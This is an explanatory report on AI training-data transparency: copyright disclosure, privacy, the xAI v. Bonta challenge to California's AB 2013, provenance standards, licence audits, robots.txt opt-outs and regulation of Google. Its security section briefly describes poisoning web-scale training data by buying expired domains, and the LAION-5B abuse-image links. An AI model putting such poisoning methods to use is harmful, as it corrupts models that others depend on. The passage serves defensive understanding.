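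The foundation is right that nobody can determine the copyright status of everything on the web. But a developer can record the address a novel was copied from, or search for the novel when the author sends in the text, without knowing whether it is under copyright. The author can then prove that she owns the copyright, as she would have to in court anyway. The person with the best information therefore does the hardest part of the work, and only for works that somebody asks about.

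Disclosure still takes some work, because a dataset may contain only an excerpt of the novel, or a badly scanned copy that a simple search would miss. xAI says that finding and summarising its records would take substantial time, and that the burden grows with the age of the model. That is a reasonable argument for asking developers to disclose less about old models, but it is much less persuasive for future ones, because developers can keep records as they collect the data. The burden on start-ups is also smaller if they use an existing dataset whose creator already keeps such records.

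### The privacy of people in the data

OpenAI has had a serious argument when it has resisted handing over data on privacy grounds. In November 2025 a magistrate judge in the New York Times litigation ordered it to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of them were irrelevant to the case and that users expected their conversations to stay private. Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026, partly because of the removal of those details and the limits on who could read the conversations. The plaintiffs wanted the conversations as evidence of what ChatGPT produces, but such conversations can also be training data.

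Publishing them would be far worse than showing them to a few lawyers. Scraped web pages raise the same privacy problem. If the woman on the health forum has deleted her post, a published dataset would put it back online. Removing her name or pseudonym might not help, because a neighbour could recognise her from her age, town and illness.

Privacy is an objection to publishing the data itself, but a list of sources need not contain anyone's medical history. On personal information, AB 2013 requires developers to disclose only whether the datasets include any. Secrecy also poses a privacy risk. A group of AI researchers and two non-profits told the appeals court in xAI's case that "undisclosed training data can conceal personal information", according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

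Tools for searching training data need more care than summaries of it, because a tool that let anyone look up a private person's name would be useful to stalkers. A developer therefore has good reason to check who is asking before answering questions about personal data. Letting anyone look up a published novel does little harm.

### Security

OpenAI gave safety as a reason for withholding details of GPT-4's data, but didn't explain what harm a description would do. Published datasets do carry some known risks, however.

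One reason to withhold training data is the risk of poisoning, where an attacker plants material in the data to change how a model behaves. LAION-400M, a forerunner of the LAION-5B dataset, is a public list of image addresses with captions, and anyone training on it downloads the images from the original websites. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that some of those websites' domain names had expired, and calculated that an attacker could have bought enough of them to control 0.01% of the images for $60. They suggested publishing each address with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, so that downloaders can tell whether the file has changed. This doesn't work well for pages that change for innocent reasons. But a finished model is safe from this attack, because changing a website now doesn't alter the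 copy the developer already trained on.

A public dataset can also lead people to illegal material. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B included links to more than 1,000 verified images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in August 2024. The links were dangerous because anyone could download the list, but that access also let Thiel find them. If a closed image model's training data contains similar material, the public has to rely on its developer to look for it and to admit what it finds.

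Developers may also filter out dangerous technical material, such as detailed instructions for growing a pathogen. An exact list of what they removed would help people who want to cause harm find that material, and contributors don't need the list.

### xAI v. Bonta

xAI filed its complaint against Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). As the law firm Goodwin (2026) summarises the complaint, xAI wanted the court to declare the law unconstitutional and permanently forbid Bonta to enforce it. The next day the company posted a short summary that, it said, gave away no secrets. On 16 January it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would protect it from enforcement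 until the case was over.

xAI's property claim relies on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Disclosing them could be a taking if the government promised confidentiality, but not if the company handed over the data knowing that officials might disclose it. xAI argues that a trade secret's whole value lies in keeping others out, so forced publication is automatically a taking. It compares the disclosure law to a California rule that let union organisers onto farms, which the Supreme Court held to be a taking in 2021.

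If the court doesn't accept that, xAI asks it to weigh the company's losses and expectations. xAI began investing in its datasets in early 2023, and legislators introduced AB 2013 in January 2024. Sokhansanj agrees that the law's coverage of older models could strengthen the claim. The argument is weaker for Grok-3 and Grok-4, because xAI released them in 2025, after the governor had signed the law. However, xAI may have collected some of their data before then.

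xAI's free speech claim is that California is forcing it to say things it would rather not say. The outcome depends heavily on which of three tests the court applies. Under strict scrutiny, California would need a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it, and few laws survive. Under the intermediate test from *Central Hudson*, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. *Zauderer* is the most lenient, and generally lets a state require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts if the burden isn't excessive. xAI wants strict scrutiny, partly because the law exempts models for security, aircraft and national defence, which it describes as discrimination between viewpoints. Sokhansanj finds that point weak. xAI adds that the law would fail even the intermediate test, because consumers care how a model performs and learn nothing useful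 from its list of datasets.

xAI's remaining claim is that the law is too vague to obey. The law doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and a company can't tell whether a "high-level summary" means 100 words or 100 pages. It also refers in one place to data used to train a model and in another to data used to develop it, which xAI considers a much larger category.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. California had argued that xAI had no right to sue because the state hadn't tried to enforce the law. According to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), Bernal disagreed because xAI had complied only partly and the state would not rule out acting against it.

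On the property claim, Bernal accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets (quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). But he found xAI's account of its own secrets too abstract, criticizing "generalizations and hypotheticals" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). According to PPC Land, xAI conceded in its complaint that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". It never alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

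xAI was in an awkward position, since a company that describes its secrets precisely in public no longer has them. But US courts often let companies file such details under seal. xAI could still win this claim if it showed the court a particular source or method that rivals don't know and that AB 2013 would make it reveal.

Bernal came closer to agreeing with xAI on free speech. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide which model to use, which ruled out strict scrutiny. He was inclined to think the law might meet the *Zauderer* standard, but the Supreme Court has rarely used that standard outside misleading advertising, so he used the *Central Hudson* test instead.

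The judge said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from information about training data. For example, someone with a medical question might want to know whether a model was trained on medical sources. But he thought the lawsuit might show that summaries of training data are of limited use, or that California had demanded more than it needed. xAI had therefore shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but not the likelihood that an injunction requires.

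He found the vagueness claim less convincing. xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint, and the law's twelve listed topics give a developer a fair idea of what to disclose. He left the difference between "training" and "development" data for later in the case.

Little of this concerns contributors. California defended AB 2013 as a law for consumers, so the court asked whether the summaries help people choose a chatbot. Bernal noted that "consumer curiosity" alone is generally not a strong enough interest. A law designed to help authors find out whether someone copied their books would serve a more concrete interest, which developers would find harder to dismiss as curiosity.

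In its appeal, xAI told the Ninth Circuit in May that the ruling was "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). Its opening brief focused on the remark about curiosity, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). xAI argued that curiosity was the only interest California had put forward, and that Bernal had merely speculated that the state might find a better one. The criticism seems fair if xAI has described the state's case accurately, because *Central Hudson* requires California to justify the law.

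Bonta replied in July that facts that help consumers choose between products are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state also argued that xAI still hadn't identified a specific secret the law would make it publish.

Several groups filed briefs on California's side. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares the summary to an ingredient label and notes that AB 2013 doesn't require developers to hand over datasets, algorithms or source code. The comparison works fairly well, because a US food label lists the main ingredients in order of weight but doesn't give the recipe. The group also mentions that creative workers care whether developers pay artists for training data, which is closer to the contributors' own interest. The Knight Institute's *xAI v.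 Bonta* (2026) argues for a relaxed test for any law that promotes accurate information about commercial products.

xAI said in its reply brief of 4 September that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). When the court heard the case on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question is reasonable, since the summary this law requires must cover twelve topics but is "not limited to" them.

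The Ninth Circuit had not ruled by 28 November. It is deciding only whether xAI should get temporary protection, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case in the meantime. AB 2013 remains in force.

The court's reasoning could matter more than which side wins. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that if the judges apply strict scrutiny, companies could challenge almost any disclosure law, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require AI developers to publish safety information. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten fewer laws. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, told Transformer that he expects the courts to side with California.

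### Which information can reasonably stay secret

SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, as Sokhansanj notes, while AB 2013 has no such provision. Adding one would answer much of xAI's property claim. But if a developer could black out whatever it called a secret, it might black out everything that a contributor would want to know. A workable exception would have to specify which kinds of information qualify. On the arguments so far, a reasonable division might be:

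| Information | Claim to secrecy | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture proportions | Good | Costly to discover and easy to copy |
| Filtering code and cut-off scores | Good | Rivals could use them at once |
| Vendor prices and instructions to annotators | Good | They reveal bargaining positions and research plans |
| Full text of private conversations and posts | Good | Publication would expose the people in them |
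| Lists of dangerous material removed | Good | They would help people find it |
| Public sources that rivals haven't noticed | Arguable | Rivals could copy them, but contributors may have no other way to find out |
| Vendor names and annotators' pay | Weak | Many people know them, and they reveal little about the model |
| Well-known sources and announced licences | Poor | Rivals already know |
| Rough sizes, types of data and collection dates | Poor | Too general to copy |
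| Whether a developer used a particular work, and where it got it | Poor when the owner asks | One answer reveals little about the whole dataset |

Contributors don't need most of the information that developers have good reason to keep secret. An author can enforce her copyright without knowing what share of the training data was fiction, and an annotator can dispute a claim about her pay without seeing the filtering code.

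The main conflict is over public sources that competitors haven't noticed. A developer that found an excellent but little-known chemistry forum has a legitimate commercial reason not to name it, and the chemists who wrote the posts have an equally good reason to want to know that their work was used. The developer could tell the forum's owner and members privately, or let an independent inspector examine the list of sources in confidence. Neither option guarantees secrecy, since a forum member, for example, could post the name publicly. But the developer chose to build a product on a source that anyone could read, so it seems fairer for the developer to bear that risk than for the chemists not to know.

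## Recording where data came from

To tell the chemists that it used their forum, a developer must still know which posts came from there. It therefore needs a provenance record that stays with the data from collection onwards. W3C's *PROV-DM*, a web standard, defines provenance as a record of the people, organisations and activities involved in producing or delivering a piece of data. For training data, the record should cover where each document came from, who made it, on what terms the developer got it and how it has changed since. Several provenance standards exist, but most describe whole datasets, while contributors usually want to know about single works.

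### What the standards cover

Electronic components come with a datasheet that lists their properties. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed one for datasets. It consists of questions in seven groups: why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. Several of the questions, which *A Capability Maturity Model for Urban Dataset Meta-data* (2024) reprints, matter to contributors, including how much crowdworkers earned and whether the dataset relies on outside material such as websites or other datasets. If the data describes people, the creators should also state whether they got it directly from them, according to the summary in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025).

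Gebru and colleagues recommend that dataset creators read all the questions before collecting any data, so that they spot problems early, and then answer each group of questions at the relevant stage. The answers are written in prose, which suits a reader with one dataset but not a developer combining three hundred. *Data Cards* (2022), a template from Google researchers, uses more fixed options. It has separate fields for the data the creators kept and the data they collected but left out, and it lets them enter "Unknown" as the collection method. That option is useful because a blank could mean either that the method is unknown or that nobody checked.

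Croissant is a format for recording this kind of information as metadata that software can read. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, released the first version in 2024. *Croissant* (2024) describes four layers: general facts about the dataset, the files in it, how those files divide into records, and what the records mean for machine learning. The current version, 1.1, dates from 29 January 2026 and adds a standard way to record provenance. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) lets creators attach a source, a processing step and a responsible person or program to a whole dataset, one file, one column or a single value. They can also attach conditions that software can check, such as limiting use to non-commercial research on Alzheimer's disease.

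Croissant could therefore support a record for each work, but it doesn't require one. The compulsory fields include the dataset's name, description, licence, creator and publication date, and none of them concerns the individual works inside it. In the specification's example of a crawled file, the entry names the Common Crawl Foundation and gives the time the crawl ended, but doesn't name the people who wrote the pages. Another example attaches the annotator's identification number, gender and age to every label. A developer shouldn't publish these details, but they would let it tell an annotator which of her labels it had used.

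MLCommons (2026) counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata, while the Open Data Institute, which helped write version 1.1, counts more than 800,000 on the hosting site Hugging Face alone. Neither count measures how many have useful provenance information, since a hosting site can generate a basic Croissant file from what the uploader has already written. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine learning conference, now requires researchers who submit a dataset to add metadata on how they created it and what its limitations are. The rule doesn't apply to datasets that companies assemble privately for their own models.

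Companies that buy data have also written a standard. The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large businesses, proposed eight provenance standards in November 2023 and cut them to three in version 1.0.0, released in mid-2024. In Help Net Security's *Cross-industry standards for data provenance in AI* (2024), the Alliance's director describes the essentials as where a dataset came from, how it was created and whether it is legal to use. Lisa Bobbit's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the baseline information as a unique identifier, the issuer and source, dates, the method of creation, privacy levels, storage and processing locations, and the licence.

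The standards body OASIS announced in March 2025 that it would develop this work further. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened a draft dated 7 May to public comment until 12 June. The Alliance's 1.0.0 therefore still seems to be the latest finished version.

Garrepy points out in *Data & Trust Alliance Releases v1.0.0 of Data Provenance Standards* that these standards apply to a dataset as a whole. This works well for a company that licenses pharmacy sales figures from one supplier, but a web crawl has millions of authors, and a single source entry can't distinguish between them.

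### How provenance gets lost

Suppose a blogger posts a plum cake recipe with a licence in the page's footer. A crawler saves the page, but the program that extracts the main text may discard the footer. C4, the filtered Common Crawl dataset, contains only lines that ended in punctuation such as a full stop, so a line like "© 2019 Ana Ruiz" would have been removed. It does include each page's address and date, which are often sufficient to find the page again.

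Records of where data came from can disappear when somebody repackages a dataset. A researcher who merges twenty datasets may keep only the text, because the other columns don't match, and then put one licence on the whole collection. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *The Data Provenance Initiative* that people who repackage data often replace the original conditions with stricter or looser ones. Later users then cite the collection instead of the original datasets. After the data has been repackaged a few times, hardly anyone may know where the text came from.

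Removing duplicates improves a dataset, but it can change a work's apparent source. If a recipe-sharing site has copied the plum cake post, the developer may keep that copy and delete the one from the blog. When the blogger asks whether her website is in the data, the developer will search for its address and truthfully answer no, even though the data contains her post. The developer could prevent this by saving the addresses of the duplicates it removes.

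Filtering makes it harder to show that a work was left out of the training data. If the filter deletes pages without keeping a log, the developer knows what it collected but not what it trained on. Its list of sources may then include websites from which the filter removed every page.

Developers also translate documents to get more text in languages that have little of it. A German version of the recipe shares almost no words with the original, so searching for the blogger's sentences or a hash of her text won't find it. Copyright normally covers translations, so she may have a claim, but nobody can trace the translation to her recipe unless the developer recorded the connection.

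Synthetic data can be impossible to trace to the people whose work it draws on. When a model rewrites a single document, the developer can record which document it was. But often a model writes from a short instruction, drawing on everything it learned in training. In 2023, Stanford researchers published Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model. They could name the model, but not the people whose writing it had learned from, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed its training data. Anyone who trains a model on Alpaca has the same problem, and so does anyone who trains on that model's output.

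The terms attached to synthetic data can also get lost. OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. Mahari and colleagues give the example of WizardCoder, a programming model whose makers trained it on OpenAI output but licensed it for commercial use.

### How often licences are missing or wrong

Mahari and colleagues, a group of lawyers and AI researchers, audited 1,858 datasets in 44 popular collections. All were for fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, so the results don't cover the web text used in pretraining.

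For each dataset, the auditors gathered every licence reported in its paper and on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code. They then looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data rather than to the accompanying code. They recorded whether it allowed commercial use, required credit, or required adaptations to carry the same licence. If a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest. Finally, they added information that a cautious legal team might want, such as the original source of the text and who had compiled it.

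GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code gave no licence for between 69% and 72% of the datasets. Even after doing their own research, the auditors couldn't find a licence for about 30% of the datasets. They also report that the sites' labels were too permissive for 29% of datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code, often because someone had mistaken the code's licence for the data's.

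Those error rates include missing labels, since the auditors counted a blank as too permissive if the creators had set a restriction. The figures for Hugging Face separate missing labels from wrong ones. Of the 432 datasets that the auditors classed as limited to non-commercial or academic use, Hugging Face labelled 122 as open to commercial use and gave no licence for another 217. Some of the 122 may be debatable, because the auditors treated OpenAI's terms as a non-commercial licence, and those terms may not bind someone who only downloaded the data.

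Even a correct licence label is weak evidence of what the contributors wanted. Most dataset creators act as if they alone own their datasets, although many only compiled text that other people wrote. A permissive licence on a collection of forum posts doesn't show that any of the forum's users agreed to it.

In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative extended its work to nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the source content in the datasets carried non-commercial restrictions. This is probably the clearest evidence that restrictions disappear as data passes from one organisation to the next.

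### A record for one blog post

The AI Alliance's *Dataset Specification*, a draft from a group of companies and universities, is a good guide to what a thorough record includes. Every derived dataset needs a new identifier and links to all the datasets it came from. The AI Alliance also limits the crawled datasets it accepts, because their provenance and licences are often mixed. The table uses similar fields, with invented entries, for the plum cake post. The entry "The blogger" means that the developer would answer the blogger if she asked and if she could show that the blog was hers.

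| Stage | Field | Entry | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Record number | 48112907 | The blogger |
| Crawl | Website | The blog's domain name | Anyone |
| Crawl | Full address | The recipe's own page | The blogger |
| Crawl | Time of collection | 14 March 2026, 09:12 | Anyone (month only); the blogger (exact time) |
| Crawl | Collector | The developer's own crawler | Anyone |
| Crawl | Author named on the page | Ana Ruiz | The blogger |
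| Crawl | Licence notice, word for word | A Creative Commons non-commercial licence | The blogger; anyone, as part of a total |
| Crawl | Opt-out signals at that time | None found | The blogger; anyone, as part of a total |
| Crawl | Hash of the page as received | A string of 64 characters | Developer only |
| Extraction | Parts removed | Footer and 14 comments | The blogger |
| Deduplication | Other addresses with the same text | One recipe-sharing site | The blogger |
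| Filtering | Quality score and cut-off | 0.81 and 0.60 | Developer only |
| Rewriting | Texts made from the post, and by which model | A German translation | The blogger |
| Training | Models trained on it | One released model | The blogger |
| Training | Batch numbers and repeats | Batches 181204 and 402377 | Developer only |

The developer should copy the licence notice exactly instead of classifying the licence as "permissive" or "restrictive", because the audit found that such classifications are often wrong. The developer also has to save opt-out signals during the crawl, since the website may change them the next day.

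The last row is the hardest to fill in. To make a training batch, software turns documents into tokens, joins them together and cuts the result into pieces of equal length, so the end of the recipe may share a piece with the start of a court ruling. The developer can find which batch contained the recipe later if it saves the order of the documents. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, did this for its Pythia models in 2023 and released tools for rebuilding the exact order. But the blogger would gain little from the batch numbers. If the developer published how many times it repeated each document, a rival could work out the proportions of the developer's data mixture.

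If the developer had bought the post in a dataset, it would need the vendor's record number and the vendor's entries for the rows about the crawl. A vendor that didn't save this information can't supply it later, so the developer should ask for a sample of complete records before signing a contract.

### Who bears the cost

Storing the records is much easier than recovering information that nobody saved. At 500 bytes each, records for ten billion documents would take up five terabytes, which fits on one hard disk.

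People often have to trace the origins of data that someone else didn't document properly. IBM reports in *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) that public provenance information can be wrong or missing, so its staff have to follow up by hand. Reviews became faster when IBM tested the Alliance's standards, but it gave no figures and had changed other processes at the same time. The Data Provenance Initiative relied on volunteers, who scanned about 500 academic papers to find the sources of text.

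Having the first collector of the data keep the record would be more efficient, since every later user could reuse it. But collectors often have little reason to do this. Academic organisations helped to create 69% of the datasets in the audit, and they rarely have lawyers available for this work or earn anything when a company uses their data. Large developers could change this by refusing undocumented data or paying for the documentation.

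After its test, IBM also advised the Alliance to keep the work manageable by asking which privacy tool a dataset's creators had used instead of whether the data was anonymised, because the second question requires legal knowledge. Similarly, an engineer can record that a page had a non-commercial notice, but may not be able to judge whether training on the page breaches the notice.

### Records made after training

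How much a developer can reconstruct about the sources of a finished model's training data depends mainly on whether it kept the data. If it has the text, it can search for a particular novel. If it also has the web addresses, it can list the websites and may find old copies of the pages in Common Crawl or the Internet Archive. It usually can't recover a website's terms on the day of the crawl, the addresses of deleted duplicates, or the pages that a filter removed without a log. A developer that has destroyed the data may be able to list little more than the collections its staff remember downloading.

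A developer can still write an honest record after a dataset has been built. Gebru and colleagues illustrated their idea with datasheets for two existing datasets, one of face photographs and one of film reviews. They chose these largely because the creators had documented them so well that many of the answers were easy to find. A developer that reconstructs a record should mark it as a reconstruction and give the evidence for each entry.

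To detect a backdated record, a reviewer can first check whether its format and contents existed on its stated date. A file in the Croissant 1.1 format can't have existed in that form before 2026. The developer may have converted an older file, in which case it should be able to produce the original. Hugging Face keeps a history of changes to its dataset pages, so the reviewer can also check whether a licence listed in a 2023 record was on the page in 2023 or was added in a later correction.

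An unusually tidy record is another warning sign, because crawls produce failed downloads, missing dates and pages in the wrong language. Since the Initiative's auditors found no licence for about 30% of their datasets, a developer that lists one for every public dataset it used has probably guessed some of them. The number of pages collected, minus those removed at each step, should also equal the number that reached training.

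The most revealing check is to pick a hundred web addresses at random and compare the developer's saved pages with copies from an independent archive. If a page is recorded as collected in March 2024 but includes a correction from 2025, the developer must have downloaded it again. A careful forger could pass all these checks by using old archive copies. Requiring the developer to deposit a hash of the record with an outsider before training began would prevent this, because any later change to the record would produce a different hash.

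## Getting permission: opt-outs, licences and payment

The record for the plum cake post had "None found" under opt-out signals. If the blogger had wanted to refuse AI training, she would probably have used robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. If she wanted money instead, she would need to license her work, but developers rarely negotiate with individual bloggers. Either way she depends on information from the developer. She can't block a specific crawler without knowing its name, or check her share of a licence fee without knowing how much of her work the developer used.

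### How robots.txt works

Martijn Koster, a Dutch software engineer, proposed robots.txt in 1994, when badly written crawlers were overloading small websites. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, made it a formal standard in 2022. A crawler that follows the standard downloads the file before it fetches any other page. The blogger's file might look like this:

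```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

In the first group, the blogger asks GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, to stay away from the whole site. The second group applies to all other crawlers and covers only the folder of drafts. If she had left out CCBot, OpenAI could still have found her recipes in Common Crawl's archive.

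Google's system is harder to check. A site can list the name Google-Extended to keep its pages out of Google's Gemini models, but no crawler has that name. Google's search crawler, Googlebot, still fetches the pages, and Google decides internally what it may use them for, so the blogger's server log would look the same whether or not Google respected her choice.

Robots.txt is a request that crawlers can ignore. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots, reported that bots ignored it in about 13% of their requests in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% two quarters earlier. TollBit benefits if publishers worry about scraping, and its figures include bots that fetch pages to answer chatbot users' questions, so they don't measure collection for training alone. Website owners can also block crawlers through services such as Cloudflare, but only if the crawlers identify themselves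 or behave in recognisable ways.

The legal effect of an opt-out is uncertain too. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* notes that courts in Germany, the Netherlands and Hungary have disagreed about what counts as a valid opt-out. In a 2024 case, a publisher's robots.txt file named several AI bots but not the one used by a news-monitoring company, and an Amsterdam court found that the file didn't reserve the publisher's rights against that company.

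### Why an opt-out doesn't follow copies

A robots.txt file covers one website. If a recipe-sharing site has copied the plum cake post, that site's operator decides whether its file allows crawlers to take the copy. The novelist can't edit a pirate library's robots.txt file, and the woman on the health forum can't edit the forum's. Neither can withdraw a page that Common Crawl archived in 2019.

EUIPO's *The Development of Generative Artificial Intelligence from a Copyright Perspective* (2025), a study for the EU's intellectual property office, distinguishes location-based opt-outs, such as robots.txt, from asset-based ones, which are attached to the work itself. A photographer can write a refusal into an image file's metadata, and it will survive copying unless someone removes the metadata. Plain text has nowhere to store metadata, so anyone who copies three paragraphs of a recipe leaves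 the notice behind.

A central register could solve part of this problem. Authors would submit their works, the register would store a fingerprint of each, and developers would remove matching text from their training data, whatever its source. Wolters Kluwer reports that in March 2026 the European Parliament asked for EUIPO to become a trusted intermediary for opt-outs. But a register would help only authors who know about it, and a fingerprint wouldn't match a translation.

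### Newer signals

Robots.txt was designed to control visits by crawlers, so a site that wants to appear in search results but not in training data has to guess which crawler does which job. In 2025 an IETF working group called AI Preferences began writing a standard vocabulary for stating how content may be used. In its 2025 drafts, a site could add the line "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" to robots.txt, or send the same preference with each page, and would no longer need a list of crawlers. But the preference is still only a request, and it applies to content at that location, so it doesn't cover copies posted elsewhere.

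Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets a site set terms for AI use as well as refuse it. The standard adds licensing terms to robots.txt, according to Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard*. A site can allow free use, require credit, or ask for a subscription or a payment, either per crawl or each time a model uses the content in an answer. RSL Collective (2025), the non-profit behind the standard, published version 1.0 in December 2025 and counted more than 1,500 endorsing organisations. The endorsements mostly show that publishers like the idea, and Engadget called enforcement an open question.

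A website that charges per crawl can count crawls in its own server log, as long as the crawlers identify themselves. But only the developer knows how often its chatbot used a page in an answer, so a publisher that charges per answer has to trust the developer's count or get a right to audit it.

Some publishers have turned to contract law. *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford, 2026) describes website terms that permit crawling only for search. The publishers plan to bill AI companies for crawling for any other purpose and to sue if they don't pay. It isn't clear that a company accepts a contract when its crawler visits a page, and the publisher must still prove the visit took place.

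### What developers have promised in the EU

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. Signatories of its copyright chapter promise to:

- write a copyright policy, keep it up to date and put someone in charge of it;
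- avoid bypassing paywalls, and exclude websites that courts or public authorities in Europe have recognised as persistent commercial infringers;
- use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, and respect other machine-readable opt-outs that are formal standards or in wide use;
- take proportionate measures to stop their models from reproducing protected works unlawfully;
- name a contact to whom rights holders can complain.

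Signatories must also tell rights holders about their crawlers and how those crawlers handle opt-outs. But they don't have to tell the blogger whether they collected her recipe before or after she edited her robots.txt file, and she would need to know that to complain.

The chapter only encourages companies with a search engine to make sure that an opt-out from training doesn't directly harm a site's place in search, although *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes it as requiring them to keep search separate from training. Its commitment on robots.txt covers only crawlers that signatories run or pay for. An earlier draft would have required signatories to ask whether the makers of other datasets had respected robots.txt, but the final version left this out.

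By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it made none of the copyright promises. Meta and xAI still have to obey the AI Act.

### How much of the web is now restricted

In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative measured how quickly websites were restricting AI crawlers. They used archived copies to track changes in the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 web domains that supplied three public training datasets, including C4. Between April 2023 and April 2024, robots.txt files came to restrict about 5% of all the text in C4 and 28% of the text from its largest and best-maintained sources. Terms of service restricted about 45% of C4, so many sites had terms that prohibited crawling their robots.txt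 files still allowed.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared reputable news sites with misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites that blocked at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Only about 9% of the misinformation sites blocked any. The two studies' percentages aren't comparable, because this one counted websites and *Consent in Crisis* mainly counted text. News publishers also have more reason than most to restrict AI crawlers.

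Neither study shows what developers actually left out, since they may still be training on older copies.

### The UK's rules for Google

Publishers have found it especially hard to refuse Google, because most of them depend on its search engine for readers. On 3 June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers withhold their content from its generative AI. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, which would include the blogger. Most of the order took effect on 3 December.

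The controls must cover both training and grounding, the CMA's term for basing answers on retrieved pages. Google must not lower a site's ranking in ordinary search results for using the controls. From March 2027, Google must also let publishers keep individual pages from being used to ground AI features in search.

The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) gives the reasons for the order and explains why the regulator didn't go further. Many publishers wanted to allow grounding, which can bring them readers, while refusing training. Google called this free-riding, because grounding depends on models that had to be trained on somebody's content. The CMA decided that more controls would make the system too complicated and weren't necessary for its aims.

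The order has two large gaps. Google doesn't have to remove content that is already in its models. It may also still use open-source datasets, although it may not get around a refusal in other ways, such as paying another company to crawl the site. Publishers objected that the exception for open-source datasets would let Google ignore their choices. The CMA replied that anyone can use such datasets, which doesn't really answer the objection. If the blogger withheld her recipes, Google could presumably still train on the copies in a public dataset.

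Google must explain in general terms how it uses publishers' content for training and grounding. It can leave out commercial information if publishing it might significantly harm its legitimate interests, but it must tell the CMA when it does. This is a sensible way to handle trade secrets, because the regulator at least learns that something is missing. Publishers will also get figures on how users engage with their content in AI search features, but not a list of the pages Google used for training.

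The CMA postponed the question of payment but promised to act if publishers still can't get fair value. Turkey's competition authority has gone somewhat further. *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an interim order of 8 October gave news publishers an opt-out as well as non-discrimination and value-based terms. The British order may also have effects outside the UK, because Google plans to offer its new controls worldwide (Stan, 2026, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*).

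### Direct deals

In a direct deal, a developer negotiates with one company that controls a large archive. The Associated Press made one of the first with OpenAI in July 2023. Wolters Kluwer cites a British Film Institute study that found more than 79 such deals signed by February 2025. Some lawsuits end in a deal too. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its case against OpenAI with a commercial agreement.

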